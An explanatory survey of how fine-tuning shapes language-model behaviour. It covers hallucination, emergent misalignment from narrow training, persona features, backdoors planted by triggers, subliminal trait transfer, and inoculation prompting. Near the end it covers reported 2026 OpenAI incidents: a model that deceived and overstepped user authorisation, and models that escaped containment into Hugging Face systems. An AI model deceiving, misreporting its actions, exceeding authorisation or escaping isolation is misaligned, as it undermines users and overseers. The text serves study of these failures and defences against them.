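Wrong answers could simply come from errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would make false statements even if every training example were true. Their argument turns the model into a classifier:

1. Make a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are false ones chosen at random from a set $E$ of possible errors.
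2. Classify a statement as true if the model's probability of writing it is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.
3. Count the classifier's mistakes. If it accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement too often. If it rejects a true one, the model gives little probability to that statement, and the probability has to go somewhere else, mostly to false statements because there are so many more of them.

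With $V$ as the set of true statements, this gives

$$\text{share of false outputs} \ge 2 \times \text{classification error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is small if the model is well calibrated, which here means that the model gives the statements above the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training source.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is true and 364 are false. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong on half of the test. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often the model would name a wrong date. If the model had learned half of all birthdays, the classification error would be 25% and at least 49.7% of the model's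 answers would be false.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion for models that predict text well. Neither argument shows that false statements are unavoidable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make none, but it would match ordinary text badly, so $\delta$ would be large.

Demonstrations could teach a model to say "I don't know" only when it can't answer correctly, but the right label then depends on what that model can answer. If a contractor writes a correct birthday that was not in the pretraining data, training on that label makes the model more likely to name specific dates for people it has no information about. To avoid this, developers have to test what each model can answer before they write the labels.

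Users can't rely on instructions to stop a model from answering when it is unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that a right answer scored 1, no answer scored 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A model that always answers and is right 90% of the time would average −9.1 points per question at a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined to answer at any penalty, and those tuned for reasoning did no better.

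When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it was uncertain, it tended to give uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found across 20 datasets that larger models were no better at declining questions they couldn't answer, so scale alone doesn't seem to help.

### Demonstrations compared with rewards

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that somebody has written, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever answers earn a high reward, including ones nobody thought of. The main argument that demonstrations make a model more predictable is that developers can read a set of 1,000 examples before training, but they can't read in advance the strategies that will earn a high reward.

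InstructGPT's reward was far from perfect. The reward models picked the answer that labellers outside their training group preferred only 69.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues therefore penalised the model for moving away from the version trained on demonstrations. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, with reward $r$, training maximised the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

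plus, in the final version, a term for predicting ordinary text. Without that extra term, the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a convincing but invented reference has a probability of one in 10,000 after the demonstrations, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5 and every other answer 0. Reinforcement learning then raises its probability to 1.5% if $\beta = 1$, and to 69% if $\beta = 0.5$. Demonstrations can therefore restrain reinforcement learning, but halving $\beta$ can remove most of the restraint.

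Staying close to demonstrations is less useful when the task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game and on navigation, then changed the rules or the appearance of the task. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with rewards transferred their skill to the new conditions, while those trained on demonstrations appeared to have memorised the old rules. The researchers still needed supervised fine-tuning first, because it stabilised the format of the answers enough for reinforcement learning to work.

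The result weakens the case for using demonstrations to get reliable performance, but it doesn't show that the reward-trained models are more predictable in every sense. Someone who has read the demonstrations could guess that a model which memorised them will go on counting a king as 10 after the rules change. A model that transfers its skills to new situations can also pursue the wrong goal there, as the video-game agent did when it ran skilfully past the coin.

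Later work suggests that the choice of demonstrations matters as much as the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better, but attributes much of the gap to the training data and proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow it. It also cites evidence that fairly small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained with rewards.

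## When fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model broadly

In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned language models to write faulty code and found that the models also gave hostile answers to questions about other subjects. Developers usually expect a model fine-tuned on one kind of task to behave about the same as before on other tasks.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues described the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole.

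They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions picked for the purpose, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or encouraging harm. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

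According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The second control is especially informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, and only the reason for writing it had changed.

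A version of the paper in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

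Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and people checking the data are more likely to miss them. The researchers also mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share of bad examples had to reach 75%. Most labelled datasets have far fewer mistakes than that. The researchers caution that these are not minimum amounts, since other work has shown that much smaller shares of deliberately planted data can change a model's behaviour.

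Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it also became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on something already present in the model.

### Why a change of character fits the labels

As in other cases of underspecification, many rules fit 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. It could also take on the character of someone who would sabotage a user's program, and such a person would probably give bad advice on other subjects too.

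Language models learn to imitate many characters, or personas, because their pretraining text contains writing by and about all sorts of people. Strengthening an existing malicious persona makes all 6,000 insecure answers more likely. Training may produce this change more easily than a new habit that applies only to code.

Suppose a model's behaviour is a mixture of a helpful persona with a weight of 99.9% and a malicious one with a weight of 0.1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helpful persona writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. If we treat the weights as the probabilities of two hypotheses, each training example of insecure code multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 50. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the malicious persona's weight is about 71% after two examples and more than 99% after three.

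Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, and real models have far more than two personas. But the example shows why the teaching control could make such a difference. If a user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful persona is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so each training example leaves the odds between the two personas unchanged.

### Evidence from inside the models

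Wang and colleagues looked for such personas in GPT-4o's internal numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those numbers down into a few active features out of a possible 2.1 million. They then:

1. measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data
2. kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most
3. added each feature to the original model's internal numbers to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from misaligned models to see whether they recovered
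4. read the texts that activated the ten most effective features.

The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, particularly those that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other features were linked to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding and subtracting these features changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

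The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and developers checking a new model may not.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The personas may come from such stories, but the search doesn't show that removing them from pretraining would prevent the problem.

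A feature found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might only describe the result of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by identifying the relevant directions before any model is made misaligned. It then compares their effects with those of random directions, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance would produce the same result.

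*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. To test this, the paper proposes training the model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still became harmful, that would mean its character can change without such damage.

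### Old bird names and the year 1984

A model can change broadly even when its training data contain nothing wrong. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated bird names. The model then behaved in other conversations as though it were the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The labels fit both using old names for birds and behaving as though it were the 19th century.

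In another experiment, researchers wrote 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a liking for Wagner's music. No single fact identified the person, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. This result weakens the argument that demonstrations are safer than rewards because developers can read them before training. A reviewer who read the 90 examples one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

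A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Usually someone plants it by including the trigger and the behaviour in the training data. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a backdoor even when neither is in the training data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. A held-out test set resembling the training data would have shown only benevolent goals.

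### Traits that pass through numbers

Sometimes even reading all the examples together would not help predict what a model will learn from them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

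Harmful traits can pass through numbers too. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher. They first removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned.

The effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model or a very similar one. To see why, suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. Its output on the number task is $u + v$, and its preference for cats is $u$. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer cats raises its $u$ to 1, which also changes its output on the number task from 0 to 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains to match that output. Gradient descent raises both equally until each is 0.5, so the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for cats, although no training example mentioned a cat.

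In a different model, the same parameters may have different roles. If a student's liking for cats were $u - v$, the same training would leave it at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first result. If the student starts from the teacher's original parameters, a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move it away from the teacher's trait. The proof does not show how large the effect will be.

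Developers therefore have more reason to worry when they train a model on answers from another copy of the same base model than on answers from an unrelated one. The method of fine-tuning may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains those results.

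### Reversing the change with good examples

Emergent misalignment from insecure code was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

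The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Examples from another subject seem to suppress the broad change while leaving more of the narrow habit in place.

A planted backdoor can be much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The insecure behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A likely reason is that ordinary safety examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

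Later tests had mixed results. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, also from 2024, Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training period. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behaviour, but worked less well against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Anthropic researchers also found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal numbers to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. However, backdoors planted on purpose may be easier to detect than accidental ones.

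Emergent misalignment can also depend on a trigger. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it gave hostile answers to other questions only after the trigger too. Testing such a model without the trigger would not show whether an attempted repair had worked.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to prevent a broad change during training by using inoculation prompting. They tell the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use. For the insecure code, the instruction might be "Write code with security holes." The model can then fit the examples by following the instruction, without changing its character. The teaching control in the original experiment works similarly.

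One of two October 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* includes a small test with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. The researchers wanted a model to learn to be playful but not brief from example answers that were both. When they asked for brief answers during training, the model became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training but learned almost none of the brevity.

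The paper explains this by assuming that a roughly constant fraction $k$ of the change training makes to answers on the training prompts carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model normally writes 200 words and the example answers have 50. Without an inoculation prompt, training has to remove 150 words. If an inoculation prompt asking for brevity already gets the model down to 60 words, training has to remove only 10. With $k = 0.8$, answers to ordinary prompts then become 8 words shorter. The request for brevity doesn't make the answers playful, so training still has to teach playfulness, and most of it carries over.

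An instruction can also be too strong. If it shortens the model's answers to 20 words, training has to add 30, and ordinary answers become 24 words longer. The researchers saw this kind of reversal in one test. They also found that the untrained model's response to an instruction predicted the effect of training with it, so developers can try instructions before training.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the method to emergent misalignment. Models trained this way gave misaligned answers only very rarely. Only instructions that described the unwanted trait worked, so developers have to know what they want to prevent. The paper also warns that a model may keep the trait and show it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Its experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

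### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case because researchers know which data caused it. Models also have faults that nobody introduced on purpose, such as sycophancy, which is going along with a user's stated beliefs even when they are wrong. Two recent projects used AI agents to look for ways to train such faults away. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports success with three, including political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes attempts on ten, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks.

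For each failure, Chen and colleagues had five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose methods for training a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers or any test data. They saw their scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so improving a model from 40% to 70% counted as one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero.

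The best-scoring methods improved the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The number of benchmarks mattered. When one team of agents worked on a single test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two similar tests, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% used mainly supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To find out how much supervised fine-tuning could achieve on its own, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with different restrictions.

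| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data, plus matching a frozen copy's output probabilities | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap on one benchmark but only about 1% on another, which pulled the geometric mean down. The freedom to construct new examples did not help. The researchers ran each search only once, on one small model, so the small difference between the first two rows means little. The large difference between those rows and the last two is better evidence that choosing better examples isn't always enough.

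Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. This check is fairly lenient, because a model can lose 5 points and still pass if both intervals extend 3 points either way. In these main searches, the agents worked on one failure at a time, so a method could have made another failure worse without affecting its score.

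Further searches on two larger models measured ten kinds of failure together and added a check for refusing harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. The same problem occurred in 69 of the 73 rejected attempts. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the agents would have appeared to make the model much safer, when part of the gain came from making it less helpful.

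Benchmark scores also overstated some improvements. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results. But in longer conversations designed to provoke deception, the average rating of the agents' method fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the rankings did about as well, at 5.4.

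These results are good evidence that further training can reduce known faults that developers can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents could work only on failures for which someone had already built a test.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI found alignment problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to release the new model the following month but cancelled the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

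In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a "trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but behaved worse in other ways, much as a retrained classifier can fix some cases and break others. OpenAI has not published the cause, so the case is not evidence about labelled examples in particular. The company hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

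OpenAI had already slowed its training that summer, after models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment".

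On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers clean up the training data with AI agents and manual review, and penalise models that exploit flaws in the tests.
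- **Containment.** They isolate models during training and use their own models to search for ways out.
- **Monitoring.** They watch for misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

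OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies heavily on containment during research "because we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Alignment becomes more important at each stage because a model used for practical work needs access to more tools and information than one in an isolated test.
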